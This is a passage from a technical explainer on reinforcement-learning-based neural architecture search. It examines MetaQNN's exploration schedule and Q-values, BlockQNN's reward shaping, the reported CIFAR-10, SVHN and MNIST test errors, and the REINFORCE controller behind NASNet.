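The extra rewards also change what the agent is trying to maximise. In BlockQNN's published equations, the intermediate reward applies to steps 1 to T − 2, and the final update adds the full accuracy. With a discount of 1, the total return is

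r + (T − 2) × r/T = r(2 − 2/T)

A block with 5 steps therefore earns 1.6r, one with 10 steps earns 1.8r, and one with 20 steps earns 1.9r. The agent will prefer the longer of two equally accurate blocks. It can even prefer a longer block that is less accurate, since a 20-step block with 67.4% accuracy earns as much as a 5-step block with 80%. The effect is strongest for short blocks. At the same accuracy, going from 3 steps to 5 raises the return by 20%, but going from 18 to 20 raises it by only 0.6%. The remedy therefore cancels the early pull towards stopping but also creates a preference for length that remains after the Q-values have settled. BlockQNN also subtracts a penalty for the amount of computation a block needs, which works in the other direction.

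Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding a bonus to the reward doesn't change the best choices if the bonus for moving from s to s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ (phi) is any score for how promising a state is. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as adding a bonus and subtracting it at the next step. If every ending has a score of zero, the bonuses along a path add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every design, so they don't change which design is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and its converse, that a bonus of any other form can't guarantee the same best choices in every problem. BlockQNN's r/T has a different form, and no later step subtracts it.

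The evidence for r/T is a comparison of learning curves with and without it, starting from the same exploration. *BlockQNN* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the original paper, presents the comparison again and concludes that learning converges much faster with the extra reward. The comparison doesn't separate two possible causes of the faster learning. Credit may have reached the early layers sooner, or the reward may have pushed the agent towards longer blocks that happened to be more accurate. Comparing block lengths in the two searches, or repeating the test with a bonus of the Ng form, would help distinguish these causes.

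Later searches have also tried to reward the steps in between. *NPAS* (2020), a Q-learning search for networks that run quickly on phones, also shapes its intermediate rewards, on the grounds that nobody can measure them directly. *Coverage You Can Steer* measures a reward at each step by training the partial network built so far and using its score, which takes one training run per layer instead of one per network. These rewards also add up with length, but the program draws the number of layers beforehand, so the agent can't collect more by making the network longer. The same study also tested rewarding the agent for improving on the best design so far, but that didn't reliably beat the unshaped version and sometimes made learning unstable.

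### What the final Q-values showed

After the SVHN and CIFAR-10 searches, Baker and colleagues averaged the Q-values for each type of layer at each depth. Convolution and pooling had higher values near the start of the network, while the values of fully connected layers and of ending the network rose with depth. People had long arranged their networks in this order. The agent's only feedback was accuracy scores, but the rules of the search also favored this order by confining fully connected layers to the end of the network.

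The averages also reflect how often the agent visited each state. Every network has a first layer but only some have a tenth, so the values for deep layers have had fewer updates and remain closer to 0.5. This could explain part of the decline in the value of convolution with depth.

Deeper in the network, convolution layers with filters of size 5 had higher values than those with sizes 1 and 3. Baker and colleagues suggest that larger filters might be beneficial there, but a bias in the comparison could produce the same pattern. A filter can't be larger than its maps, so a deep layer can have size-5 filters only if earlier layers haven't shrunk the image too far, whereas it can always have size-1 filters. If networks with very small maps do worse, they lower the average for size 1 but not for size 5. Training pairs of networks that differ only in the filter size of one deep layer would be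 a fairer test.

Baker and colleagues also noticed that the agent often begins with a convolution layer of size 1, and compared this to the colour conversions people had used to prepare images. There is little support for this in the published designs. Of the 20 best networks across the three datasets, 7 start with a size-1 layer, about what one would expect from picking one of three sizes at random. Three of the seven are for MNIST, whose greyscale images have no colours to combine.

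## Step three: moving from random choices to learned ones

The agent needs to try layers whose value it doesn't yet know, which researchers call exploration. It also needs to use what it has learned to build better networks, which they call exploitation. It has about 2,700 training runs to divide between the two.

An agent that only exploited could settle on the first design that scored above 0.5, the starting value of every untried choice. Kaelbling (1996), in *Greedy Strategies*, describes a more general version of this problem, in which a few unlucky early results make the best action look worse than a mediocre one. The agent then keeps choosing the mediocre action and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

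### The ε-greedy rule

MetaQNN uses a simple compromise called the ε-greedy rule. Before choosing each layer, the agent draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above ε (epsilon), the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Otherwise it picks from all the permitted actions with equal probability. The random pick can also be the highest-valued action, so with 17 options and ε at 0.1, the agent takes that action about 90.6% of the time.

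The rule applies to each layer separately. If the agent picks a random third layer, it can still choose the fourth by looking up the best action in the state it has reached. At low values of ε, the agent therefore often tests a network with one unusual layer followed by the layers the table ranks best after it.

Baker and colleagues lowered ε in steps from 1 to 0.1. *Practical Block-wise Neural Network Architecture Generation* used a similar schedule for BlockQNN, whose agent designs 64 blocks per round for 178 rounds. The last two columns below are calculated from the rule for a design with ten choices.

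| ε | Networks in MetaQNN | Blocks in BlockQNN | Average number of random choices in ten | Chance that none of the ten is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,500 | 6,080 (95 rounds) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 448 (7 rounds) | 9 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.8 | 100 | 448 (7 rounds) | 8 | 0.00001% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 448 (7 rounds) | 7 | 0.0006% |
| 0.6 | 150 | 640 (10 rounds) | 6 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 640 (10 rounds) | 5 | 0.1% |
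| 0.4 | 150 | 640 (10 rounds) | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 150 | 640 (10 rounds) | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 150 | 640 (10 rounds) | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.1 | 150 | 768 (12 rounds) | 1 | 34.9% |
| Total | 2,700 | 11,392 | | |

The last column is (1 − ε)¹⁰. At ε = 0.5 the agent follows its Q-values for half of its choices, but only about one network in a thousand is built entirely from those choices. Longer designs contain more random choices at the same ε. With twenty choices and ε = 0.1, the chance that none of them is random is 12%.

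### Why the random phase is so long

MetaQNN's agent designs 56% of its networks entirely at random, and BlockQNN's agent designs 53% of its blocks that way. If every network took equally long to train, MetaQNN's random phase would have taken about five of the search's eight to ten days. Baker and colleagues say they wanted to give the agent adequate time to explore before it began to exploit.

By a rough estimate, even 1,500 networks cover the table thinly. The agent has 15 options for the first layer, so it tries each about 100 times. By the fifth layer, the table has about 800 combinations of state and action, and only about 800 random networks get that far. Only a few hundred reach a tenth layer, so the agent has tried most of the choices at that depth once or not at all.

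Random networks tend to be short because the agent can stop after any layer. After a convolution layer with large maps, 2 of the 17 options end the network. About 12% of random designs therefore stop after one layer, and more than half have six layers or fewer. If every possible design were equally likely to be drawn, nearly all the networks would have the maximum length, because each extra layer multiplies the number of designs by more than ten.

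The schedule counts only unique networks, so repeats don't use up any of the 1,500 places. There are 30 possible one-layer designs, and the agent soon starts to repeat them. Repeats are also common at the end of the schedule, when ε = 0.1. About a third of ten-choice designs then contain no random choice, and they repeat the design the agent currently ranks highest unless an update has changed the ranking. The 150 networks trained at that stage are therefore mostly variations on the top-ranked design.

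Baker and colleagues stopped lowering ε at 0.1 because they wanted several good networks to analyse and to combine into an ensemble, which pools their predictions. With ε at zero, the agent would have built the same design over and over.

### What the rise in accuracy shows

In Baker and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on SVHN rose from 52.25% at ε = 1, when choices were random, to 88.02% at ε = 0.1. The rolling average over 100 networks stayed flat while ε was 1 and then climbed as ε fell. By the last stage, the networks were also much more concentrated at high accuracies, and the same happened on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

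During the flat stretch, the agent was updating its Q-values after every network but not yet using them, so the flat accuracy doesn't show that it had learned nothing. Part of the later climb would have occurred even if the updates had stopped after network 1,500, because a lower ε makes the agent use the Q-values more often. To separate this effect from that of further learning, one could build a network from the highest Q-values every hundred networks or so, throughout the search, and plot the accuracy of those networks alone.

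Still, a rise of 36 points is good evidence that the table contained useful information by the end. If the Q-values were unrelated to accuracy, we would not expect the agent to design better networks by relying on them more, although it might settle on a good design by luck.

We can infer much less about the best network from the average. Suppose 46% of the random networks did no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten categories, and the other 54% scored 88%. The average would be about 52%. An agent that learned only to avoid the failures would raise the average to 88% without producing a network better than the good random ones. The real accuracies varied more than this, but many random designs, such as those with one or two layers, are likely to do badly.

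The best network could even get worse while the average improved. The random phase might produce one network with 92% accuracy and hundreds of poor ones, while every network in the final stage reaches 88%. Since the user keeps only the best network or the best few, the last 1,200 training runs would then have been no use.

In the BlockQNN paper's search on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories, the average accuracy after a short training run rose from 56% in the random phase to 65% in the last stage. But the paper judges the search by how much its top networks improved, because the aim is to find the best design, not to raise the average. The search also did well by that standard, since the top two blocks both came from the final stage. A separate comparison would be needed to tell whether a purely random search with the same budget would have found equally good blocks.

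A much smaller search showed a similar rise in the average. In *Meta-learning Convolutional Neural Architectures for Multi-target Concrete Defect Classification*, Mundt, Majumder and colleagues (2019) used a modified MetaQNN to design networks that recognise cracks, corrosion and other damage in photographs of bridges. They trained 200 networks: 100 at ε = 1, 10 at each step from 0.9 to 0.3, and 15 each at 0.2 and 0.1. Their average over 20 networks began to improve once the random phase ended.

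They kept the proportions of the original schedule but changed other settings to suit the smaller budget. The Q-learning rate was 0.1 instead of 0.01, so ten updates moved an estimate about as far toward its target as a hundred do in the original. They also discarded any network below 15% accuracy early in training and drew another, which kept the worst failures out of the average. The result suggests that the schedule can work with far fewer networks, but not that 200 would have been enough with MetaQNN's original settings.

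### Exploiting too early

Baker and colleagues write that too much exploration makes learning slow, while too much exploitation can leave the agent at a local optimum, a design that is better than similar designs but worse than a quite different one.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search using Deep Neural Networks and Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gave a Q-learning agent a small search space of networks with at most three convolution layers. They fixed ε at 0.2 from the start, with no random phase. Over ten trials, the agent was ahead of random search for about the first 50 networks. Then it got stuck on a design that wasn't the best, and random search overtook it. The number of networks it needed to find the best design also varied more from trial to trial than it did for random search, because the agent sometimes took a very long time to escape from a poor design.

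Escaping a weaker design is hard because it may take several random choices at once. At ε = 0.1 with 17 options, the chance of randomly picking a particular layer at a particular point is 0.1/17, or 1 in 170. If a better design requires two particular changes, and neither helps without the other, the chance falls to 1 in 28,900. For three such changes, it is about 1 in 4.9 million. The last stage of MetaQNN's schedule has only 150 networks, so the agent will almost certainly not find such a design there unless its earlier records already favour it.

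This failure can easily look like success in a plot of average accuracy. The average rises quickly and then stays high, with little spread, because nearly every new network closely resembles the same mediocre design. A plot of the best accuracy so far is more informative, especially next to the same plot for random search. If the agent's best accuracy stops improving early and random search later passes it, the agent probably began to exploit too soon.

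Part of the difficulty is that ε-greedy ignores how often the agent has tried each action. A random choice is as likely to repeat a layer that has failed fifty times as to try a new one. The search method that Wang and colleagues were proposing, AlphaX, keeps a count for every action in every state. It chooses the action with the highest value of

average accuracy + 2c √(2 log N(s) / N(s, a))

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took that action there, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for rarely tried actions and shrinks as the agent tries them, so each state has, in effect, its own schedule.

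In the small search space, AlphaX found the best design 2.3 times as fast as both Q-learning and random search. On NASBench-101, a public table of already trained networks, AlphaX needed a third as many networks as random search and two-thirds as many as Q-learning. Q-learning was therefore about twice as efficient as random search on that benchmark, so an ε-greedy agent doesn't always get stuck. The small experiment is also weak evidence about MetaQNN's own schedule, which starts with 1,500 random networks before any exploitation.

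### Exploring too much, or too little

If a search tries too many random networks, its average stays flat for a long time and is still climbing when the budget runs out. A rise in the last stage isn't enough to diagnose this problem, because the average tends to climb whenever ε falls. A better test is to hold ε at 0.1 for a few hundred more networks. If the average keeps rising, the agent was still learning, and the schedule left it too little time to use what it learned.

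A weak rise can have causes other than the schedule. To save compute, Zhong and colleagues ran a version of BlockQNN in which a statistical model predicted each block's accuracy, so the program didn't have to train it. With the same schedule, the average climbed unsteadily from 56% to only 60%, compared with 65% in the original search. They suspect that errors in the predictions caused the weaker result.

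The original BlockQNN paper reports that results improved with a longer random phase, because the agent saw a wider range of blocks. It gives no figures for this and doesn't say whether the extra random blocks added to the total or replaced blocks from later stages. If they added to the total, some of the improvement may come from trying more blocks overall.

More exploration might also have helped MetaQNN on CIFAR-10, where Baker and colleagues suspect the agent explored the larger search space too briefly. Random designs are usually short, so probably fewer than 200 of the 1,500 random networks had the full 18 layers. The agent therefore had very few records of the deepest designs when it began to exploit what it had learned.

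The best networks from the two searches fit this explanation. On SVHN, the top five have test errors between 2.24% and 2.36%, which suggests that the agent had found a region with many good designs. On CIFAR-10, the errors range from 6.92% to 11.63%, so the best network looks more like an isolated find. But Baker and colleagues also suggest that the short training runs may have suited CIFAR-10 less well and made some good designs look poor. More random networks wouldn't fix that. Repeating the search with a longer random phase, and separately with longer training runs, would show which mattered more.

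## Scoring the networks the search finds

The agent's Q-values depend on accuracy figures that each come from one short training run. After the search, Baker and colleagues trained the ten networks with the highest accuracy for much longer before measuring the test errors they published.

### The short training run

Baker and colleagues trained every candidate for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, they set aside 5,000 images for validation and trained on the other 45,000 in batches of 128, which comes to about 7,000 weight updates per candidate. The learning rate started at 0.001 and dropped to a fifth of its value every five epochs, so the updates became finer.

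Some networks learn nothing at first, for example because the adjustments are too large for that arrangement of layers. If a network did no better than guessing after its first epoch, the program cut the learning rate to 40% of its value and started again, up to five times. By the fifth restart, the rate was about a hundredth of the original. Without restarts, the agent would have recorded roughly 10% accuracy for a design that only needed smaller adjustments, and lowered the Q-values of its layers. The program did not restart networks that learned slowly but still did better than guessing.

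Each dataset's search took 8 to 10 days on ten GPUs, or 43 to 53 GPU-minutes per network. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) report in *Striving for Simplicity* that fully training one hand-designed network on CIFAR-10 took up to ten hours on a GPU of the time. They compared twelve variants at four learning rates each. Those 48 runs would take at most 20 GPU-days, whereas one MetaQNN search took 80 to 100. The 20-day figure leaves out preliminary experiments and the researchers' own time, which automation is meant to save.

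### Retraining the ten best

The final training on CIFAR-10 lasted 300 epochs and used all 50,000 training images, nearly 17 times as much training as in the search. Training all 2,700 candidates this much would have taken the same ten GPUs four to five and a half months. Baker and colleagues also adjusted the contrast of the images, and randomly mirrored them or shifted them by up to 5 pixels. Such alterations, called data augmentation, give the network more varied examples to learn from.

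On SVHN, the final training lasted 40 epochs but used about 600,000 images, because it included the extra set left out of the search. On MNIST, the selected networks tended to overfit the training images, so the team increased dropout and tried several strengths of a penalty on large weights.

After the agent had chosen the layers, the team tuned these final training recipes on validation images without it. The published errors therefore reflect both the agent's choice of layers and the team's tuning.

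### The test errors

| Dataset | Single network, best on validation | Ensemble of five | Best listed hand-designed network with ordinary layers | Best listed network of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.92% | 7.32% | 7.25% | 4.62% |
| SVHN | 2.28% | 2.06% | 2.35% | 1.69% |
| MNIST | 0.44% | 0.32% | 0.45% | 0.31% |

The last two columns come from Baker and colleagues' comparison tables. "Ordinary layers" means convolution, pooling and fully connected layers, the types MetaQNN could use. The tables list six hand-designed networks built from these layers. Two of them share the 7.25% on CIFAR-10: VGGnet, a 2014 design, and All-CNN, which Springenberg and colleagues built entirely from convolution layers.

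According to the paper, both the single network and the ensemble outperform all six networks they are compared with. This is true on SVHN and MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 only the single network outperforms all six, because the ensemble's 7.32% error is slightly worse than the 7.25% achieved among them.

The single network's leads are also narrow. On MNIST the lead is one image in 10,000, and on SVHN it is about 18 in 26,032. On CIFAR-10 the network misclassified 692 test images, 33 fewer than All-CNN's 725. For that difference to pass the usual 5% significance test, both networks would have to misclassify about 570 of the same images, and two networks with such different layers probably share fewer errors. Training either network again from new random weights would also change its score.

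The comparison with All-CNN is fair in one respect, since both teams mirrored their images and shifted them by up to 5 pixels. But the list of six leaves out some strong competitors. The generic layout that Snoek and colleagues tuned in 2015 also used only ordinary layers and had an error of 6.37%. A larger version of All-CNN, trained with much heavier data augmentation, had already reached 4.41%. The abstract's claim that the agent's networks "beat existing networks designed with the same layer types" is therefore too broad. A safer reading is that MetaQNN matched good hand-designed networks trained under similar conditions.

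### The size of the winning network

All-CNN has about 1.4 million weights, and MetaQNN's best CIFAR-10 network has 11.18 million, eight times as many. The agent's smaller finalists were clearly less accurate than All-CNN. One with 1.10 million weights had an error of 9.24%, and one with 1.66 million had 11.63%. This isn't surprising, because the reward depended only on accuracy, not size. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for size or slowness to the reward.

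It is somewhat unclear which network had the 6.92% error. The paper lists it for the eight-layer design, which has 11.18 million weights, but the team's project page, *MetaQNN*, lists it for a seven-layer design. In the paper, that seven-layer design has 1.66 million weights and an 11.63% error. If the page were right, the agent would have found a network nearly as compact as All-CNN and slightly more accurate.

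The paper is more likely to be right. Its text separately says that the largest and smallest of the five finalists differ by 2.32 points, which is the gap between 6.92% and 9.24%. The project page also differs from the paper on which designs earned which scores on the other two datasets, so the page's labels were probably mixed up.

### Networks with skip connections

The 4.62% error rate in the table belongs to ResNet-1001, the 1,001-layer network that MetaQNN's menu didn't allow. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) published it in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, eight months before MetaQNN appeared. ResNet-1001 makes a third fewer errors than MetaQNN's best network and has slightly fewer weights. The first version of Baker and colleagues' paper didn't include it in the comparison. The best result listed there was 6.05%, which made it easier to accept the description of MetaQNN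 as "competitive" with more complex designs. The later version added ResNet-1001 to the comparison and kept that description.

Other designs already had lower error rates by then. *Learning Identity Mappings with Residual Gates* (2016), published the same month as MetaQNN, lists Wide ResNet at 3.89% error and DenseNet at 3.74%. Both rely on skip connections and have more than twice as many weights as MetaQNN's best network.

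But size doesn't explain the advantage of skip connections. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets, a 56-layer version reached 6.97% error with only 0.85 million weights, practically matching MetaQNN's accuracy with a thirteenth of the weights. In the same paper, a plain stack of 110 layers, without skip connections, stayed above 60% error, while the version with skip connections got below 7%. MetaQNN could only build plain stacks, so raising its depth limit alone would not have closed the gap.

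Later models have surpassed all of these scores. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a general vision model with 7 billion weights reaches 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when researchers train only a simple classifier on its outputs. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports 99.1% for a much smaller model used in a similar way. Training a network from scratch to 94%, about a point above MetaQNN's best, now takes less than two seconds on one GPU, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* by the benchmark developer Fulcrum.

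### Choosing one network from the finalists

On both SVHN and MNIST, Baker and colleagues reported the test error of the finalist with the best validation score, although it wasn't the lowest. On SVHN that finalist had a test error of 2.28%, and only one other did better, at 2.24%. The gap was larger on MNIST, where the reported network had a test error of 0.44% and five of the other nine finalists did better, the best of them at 0.35%.

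This was the correct choice, since selecting on the test images would have made the results too optimistic. On MNIST, it would have lowered the published error rate by a fifth.

The mismatch also shows how poorly a validation set distinguishes networks that are nearly equal. A network with a true error of 0.44% gets about 22 of 5,000 validation images wrong, give or take 5 by chance. One with a true error of 0.35% gets about 17 or 18 wrong, so chance can easily put the two in the wrong order. The validation score could separate strong designs from poor ones among thousands of candidates, but it could not reliably rank the last ten.

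### Why one ensemble failed to help

An ensemble helps when its networks make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. It helps less when some members are much weaker than the best one.

| Dataset | Average error of the members | Best member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five networks | 9.09% | 6.92% | 7.32% |
| SVHN, five networks | 2.31% | 2.24% | 2.06% |
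| MNIST, ten networks | 0.44% | 0.35% | 0.28% |

On CIFAR-10, combining the five networks removed about a fifth of the average network's errors, a larger share than on SVHN, so the networks evidently made different mistakes. But the other four were so far behind the best of the five that the combination still did worse than the best network alone. Baker and colleagues put the best network's lead at 1 to 2 percentage points, but in their own list of networks it was 1.9 to 4.7 points.

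The gap also makes the 6.92% a less reliable measure of the method. If the agent had not proposed the winning design, the headline result would have been close to 8.8%, worse than four of the six hand-designed networks. The SVHN result is more reliable, because any of the five finalists would have produced nearly the same figure. Baker and colleagues also repeated the search ten times on a small part of SVHN to check its stability, but not on CIFAR-10.

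For MNIST, the team tried an ensemble of ten networks as well as one of five because the top ten had such similar validation errors. The larger ensemble had an error rate of 0.28%, compared with 0.31% for the best earlier result without data augmentation, a difference of three images.

### Reusing the CIFAR-10 design

A search that takes 80 GPU-days is easier to justify if the network it finds works on more than one dataset. Baker and colleagues trained the best CIFAR-10 network on three other datasets, both from random weights, which reuses only the architecture, and by fine-tuning, which continues from the weights learned on CIFAR-10.

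| Dataset | From random weights | Fine-tuned | Network from the dataset's own search | Best listed hand-designed network with ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 27.14% | 34.93% | no search | 33.71% |
| SVHN | 2.48% | 4.00% | 2.28% | 2.35% |
| MNIST | 0.80% | 0.81% | 0.44% | 0.45% |

The agent never saw CIFAR-100, so it is impressive that its design had an error 6.6 points lower than All-CNN's on that dataset. The design's extra weights may explain part of the gap, since telling 100 categories apart requires more of a network than telling ten apart. ResNet-1001 still did much better, with an error of 22.71%.

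On the other two datasets, the transferred design did worse than every hand-designed network with ordinary layers whose score the paper gives. On MNIST it made nearly twice as many errors as the network found by the search on MNIST. The paper's comment that the design "performs well" on other tasks is therefore more accurate for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs, than for digits.

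Fine-tuning never helped, and on CIFAR-100 it was almost 8 points worse than training from scratch, so the arrangement of layers transferred better than the weights did. Measuring how much the search contributed to this would require transferring randomly chosen networks of similar size for comparison.

### Familiar designs

The agent's networks, like human designs, use several convolution layers in a row between pooling layers. This is a clearer resemblance than the size-1 first layers that Baker and colleagues point out. The winning CIFAR-10 network has four convolution layers, then pooling, then two more convolution layers. Springenberg and colleagues list this pattern among the ways leading networks of 2014 departed from standard practice.

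The finalists also mostly avoid fully connected layers. Only two of the 20 have any, both for MNIST. Springenberg and colleagues had found that such layers made their own networks 0.5 to 1 point worse. The finalists don't show that the agent rediscovered this, because the search rules also limited its use of such layers. None of the five SVHN finalists shrinks its maps below 8 points wide, so the agent never had the option of a fully connected layer in those networks.

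In other ways the designs look less human. People tend to increase the number of filters in regular steps, as in All-CNN, which goes from 96 to 192 after the first reduction in map size. One of the agent's SVHN networks has convolution layers with 128, 256, 128, 256, 256, 128, 512, 256, 64 and 64 filters. This irregular sequence may help, but it is just as likely to be left over from random choices that did no harm. Retraining the network with more even filter counts would show whether the irregularity matters.

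Within its menu, MetaQNN produced networks about as accurate as the ones people had made from the same parts, but it took more computing and its networks usually had more weights. It had no means of producing a new kind of layer, whereas human designers could change the parts themselves. Springenberg and colleagues, for example, removed pooling and used convolution layers with a stride of 2 to shrink the maps instead. That idea was already two years old when MetaQNN's agent began its search, but the agent could not try it because MetaQNN's designers had fixed the stride of every convolution layer at 1.

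## Making the search cheaper

MetaQNN took 80 to 100 GPU-days, far less than the other search of November 2016, in which Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks for 50 epochs each, on 800 GPUs at once. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives the duration of that search as 28 days. That makes 22,400 GPU-days, about 250 times MetaQNN's total. (The paper's footnote labels the figure GPU-hours, which must be a slip.) *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) lists 21 to 28 days, and the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks.

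### A network that writes networks

Zoph and Le's program produces designs with a recurrent network, called the controller, instead of a table of Q-values. A recurrent network handles a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items. For each convolution layer, the controller picks a filter height, a filter width, a stride and a number of filters, in that order. At each choice, it gives every option a probability, and the program draws one option from those probabilities and uses it as an input to the next choice. For skip connections, the controller gives each earlier layer a probability of feeding into the current one. The controller can do this because its internal numbers depend on the whole design so far, which MetaQNN's state left out.

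Learning changes the controller's own weights, written θ (theta), and so changes the probabilities. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule that Williams published in 1992. For a batch of m designs with T choices each, the program moves θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

P is the probability that the controller gave to its choice, given the earlier ones. ∇ log P is the change in θ that would make this choice more likely. Rₖ is the reward for design k, and b is a baseline, here a running average of earlier rewards. All of a design's choices become more likely if its reward is above this average and less likely if it is below. Researchers call this a policy gradient method because it directly adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

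Suppose the controller gives each of four filter counts a 25% probability and picks 64 filters. In a simplified controller with one adjustable score per option and a step size of 1, a reward 0.05 above the baseline raises the probability of 64 filters to 25.9%. A reward 0.05 below the baseline lowers it to 24.1%.

The baseline b matters because accuracies are never negative. Without it, the update after almost every design would make that design's choices more likely, and the controller would learn only because some choices' probabilities rose faster than others. Subtracting b removes much of this noise without changing the average update. The probabilities of all options must add up to one, so the average of ∇ log P over the options, weighted by their probabilities, is zero, and multiplying it by the constant b still gives zero.

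REINFORCE and Q-learning assign credit differently. REINFORCE applies the same Rₖ − b to every choice in a design, so a good third layer in a bad network becomes less likely, as do all the other choices. The effects of single layers become distinguishable only over many designs. MetaQNN's update doesn't penalize a good layer for the rest of the network. REINFORCE also assumes that the designs come from the current controller, so the program can't simply replay old records as MetaQNN does. But REINFORCE needs no ε, because the controller always draws at random, and its draws become less random as it learns.

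Zoph and Le cubed the highest validation accuracy from the last five epochs and used the result as the reward. Cubing widens the differences between good networks, so accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.

The best design had 39 layers and a test error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. The researchers then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. The best hand-designed networks in their comparison, two versions of DenseNet, had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%. People also chose where the two pooling layers went and tuned the final training settings.

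Part of the advantage over MetaQNN's 6.92% error probably comes from the search space and not from REINFORCE. In a version of the search without pooling or strides, the controller found a 15-layer network with 5.50% error. When Zoph and Le removed its skip connections, the error rose to 7.97%. This shows how much the network depended on skip connections, which MetaQNN's agent could not use. It isn't a fair test of a design without them, because the controller had chosen the layers to go with the connections.

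The 12,800 networks took 22,400 GPU-days in total, an average of 42 GPU-hours each, compared with less than one for MetaQNN. Most attempts to make the search more efficient therefore tried to reduce the computation needed to score each candidate.

### Searching for one block and repeating it

Many hand-designed networks, including ResNets, repeat a small group of layers many times. A program can search for just one such group and then stack copies of it, which leaves far fewer choices to make. The copies have the same layout but learn their own weights.

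BlockQNN, the Q-learning search in *Practical Block-wise Neural Network Architecture Generation*, describes each layer of a block with five numbers: its position, its type, its filter or window size, and the positions of up to two layers that feed into it. The types are convolution (1), max pooling (2), average pooling (3), identity (4), addition (5), concatenation (6) and the end of the block (7). An identity layer passes its input on unchanged, and concatenation places two sets of maps side by side. The following code describes a simple block with a skip connection:

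| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (1, 4, 0, 0, 0) | Pass on the block's input |
| (2, 1, 3, 1, 0) | Apply a convolution of size 3 to the output of layer 1 |
| (3, 1, 3, 2, 0) | Apply a convolution of size 3 to the output of layer 2 |
| (4, 5, 0, 1, 3) | Add the outputs of layers 1 and 3 |
| (5, 7, 0, 0, 0) | End the block |

The last two numbers specify which earlier layers an action uses. This solves the problem that kept skip connections out of MetaQNN. The learning method is close to MetaQNN's, except for the added reward for intermediate steps.

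BlockQNN's agent designed 11,392 blocks of up to 23 layers. The program built a network from each block and trained it for 12 epochs on CIFAR-100. This took three days on 32 GPUs, or 96 GPU-days, about the same as a MetaQNN search. But each candidate took about 12 GPU-minutes, so the agent could try four times as many as MetaQNN did. The team then fully trained networks built from the 100 best blocks.

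On CIFAR-10, one of the top two blocks gave an error of 3.60%. A second search, limited to 10 million weights, found a block that gave 4.38% with 6.1 million weights. After people widened its layers, bringing the total to 39.8 million weights, the error fell to 3.54%, the lowest of these results. BlockQNN halved MetaQNN's error for a similar amount of computing, though it also had skip connections and a normalisation step in every convolution.

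Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues applied the same idea to the recurrent controller, and called the resulting network NASNet. Their controller designs two blocks, a normal cell that keeps the maps the same size and a reduction cell that halves their width and height. Each cell has five parts, and for each part the controller makes five choices: two inputs, an operation for each input, and a way to combine the results. A complete design takes 50 choices, however deep the final network is. The search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. That is an eleventh of the earlier total, although the chips were also faster.

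Stacking lets researchers search on small images and use the result on large ones. ImageNet, the standard large test at the time, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and training thousands of candidates on it would have taken far too much computation. Zoph and colleagues found their cells on CIFAR-10, stacked more of them and trained the new network on ImageNet from random weights. Its first guess was right for 82.7% of images, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than MetaQNN's results on digits. BlockQNN's block also transferred well, reaching 77.4% accuracy compared with 77.0% for a 152-layer ResNet, but a newer hand-made design reached 79.6%.

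In exchange, people make most of the decisions about the network as a whole. They set the number of cells, where the feature maps shrink, and the rule that doubles the number of filters each time they do. The program can't use one kind of block early in the network and a different one later. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that stacking blocks in a simple sequence may not be the best way to connect them. They also say that searching for blocks has become a universal formulation in the field.

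### Stopping training early

BlockQNN trained each candidate for 12 epochs during the search, compared with 300 for final training. The short runs save time, but networks learn at different speeds. Suppose block A reaches 60% accuracy after 12 epochs and levels off at 72%, while block B reaches 57% after 12 epochs and ends at 76%. A search that compares them only at epoch 12 keeps A, even though B is more accurate after full training.

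The short run also used a different method of adjusting the weights than the final training did, and it left out the mirrored and shifted images that the final training included. Those images help most with networks that would otherwise memorise the training set, so leaving them out can also change how the networks rank.

The team confirmed that some good blocks scored below bad ones after early stopping, and replaced the plain accuracy with a corrected reward:

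reward = early accuracy − μ log(FLOPs) − ρ log(density)

FLOPs measures how much arithmetic a block needs, and density is the number of connections divided by the number of layers. The team set μ to 1 and ρ to 8. These values make sense only if accuracy is in percent. With natural logarithms, doubling the computation then adds 0.7 points to the penalty, and doubling the density adds 5.5.

The block in the table has four working layers and four connections between them, for a density of 1. A plain chain of four layers has three connections and a density of 0.75. If both need the same computation, the block with the skip connection must score 2.3 points higher after 12 epochs to earn the same reward. The top two blocks still had skip connections and several parallel branches, so their early accuracy must have been high enough to offset the penalty.

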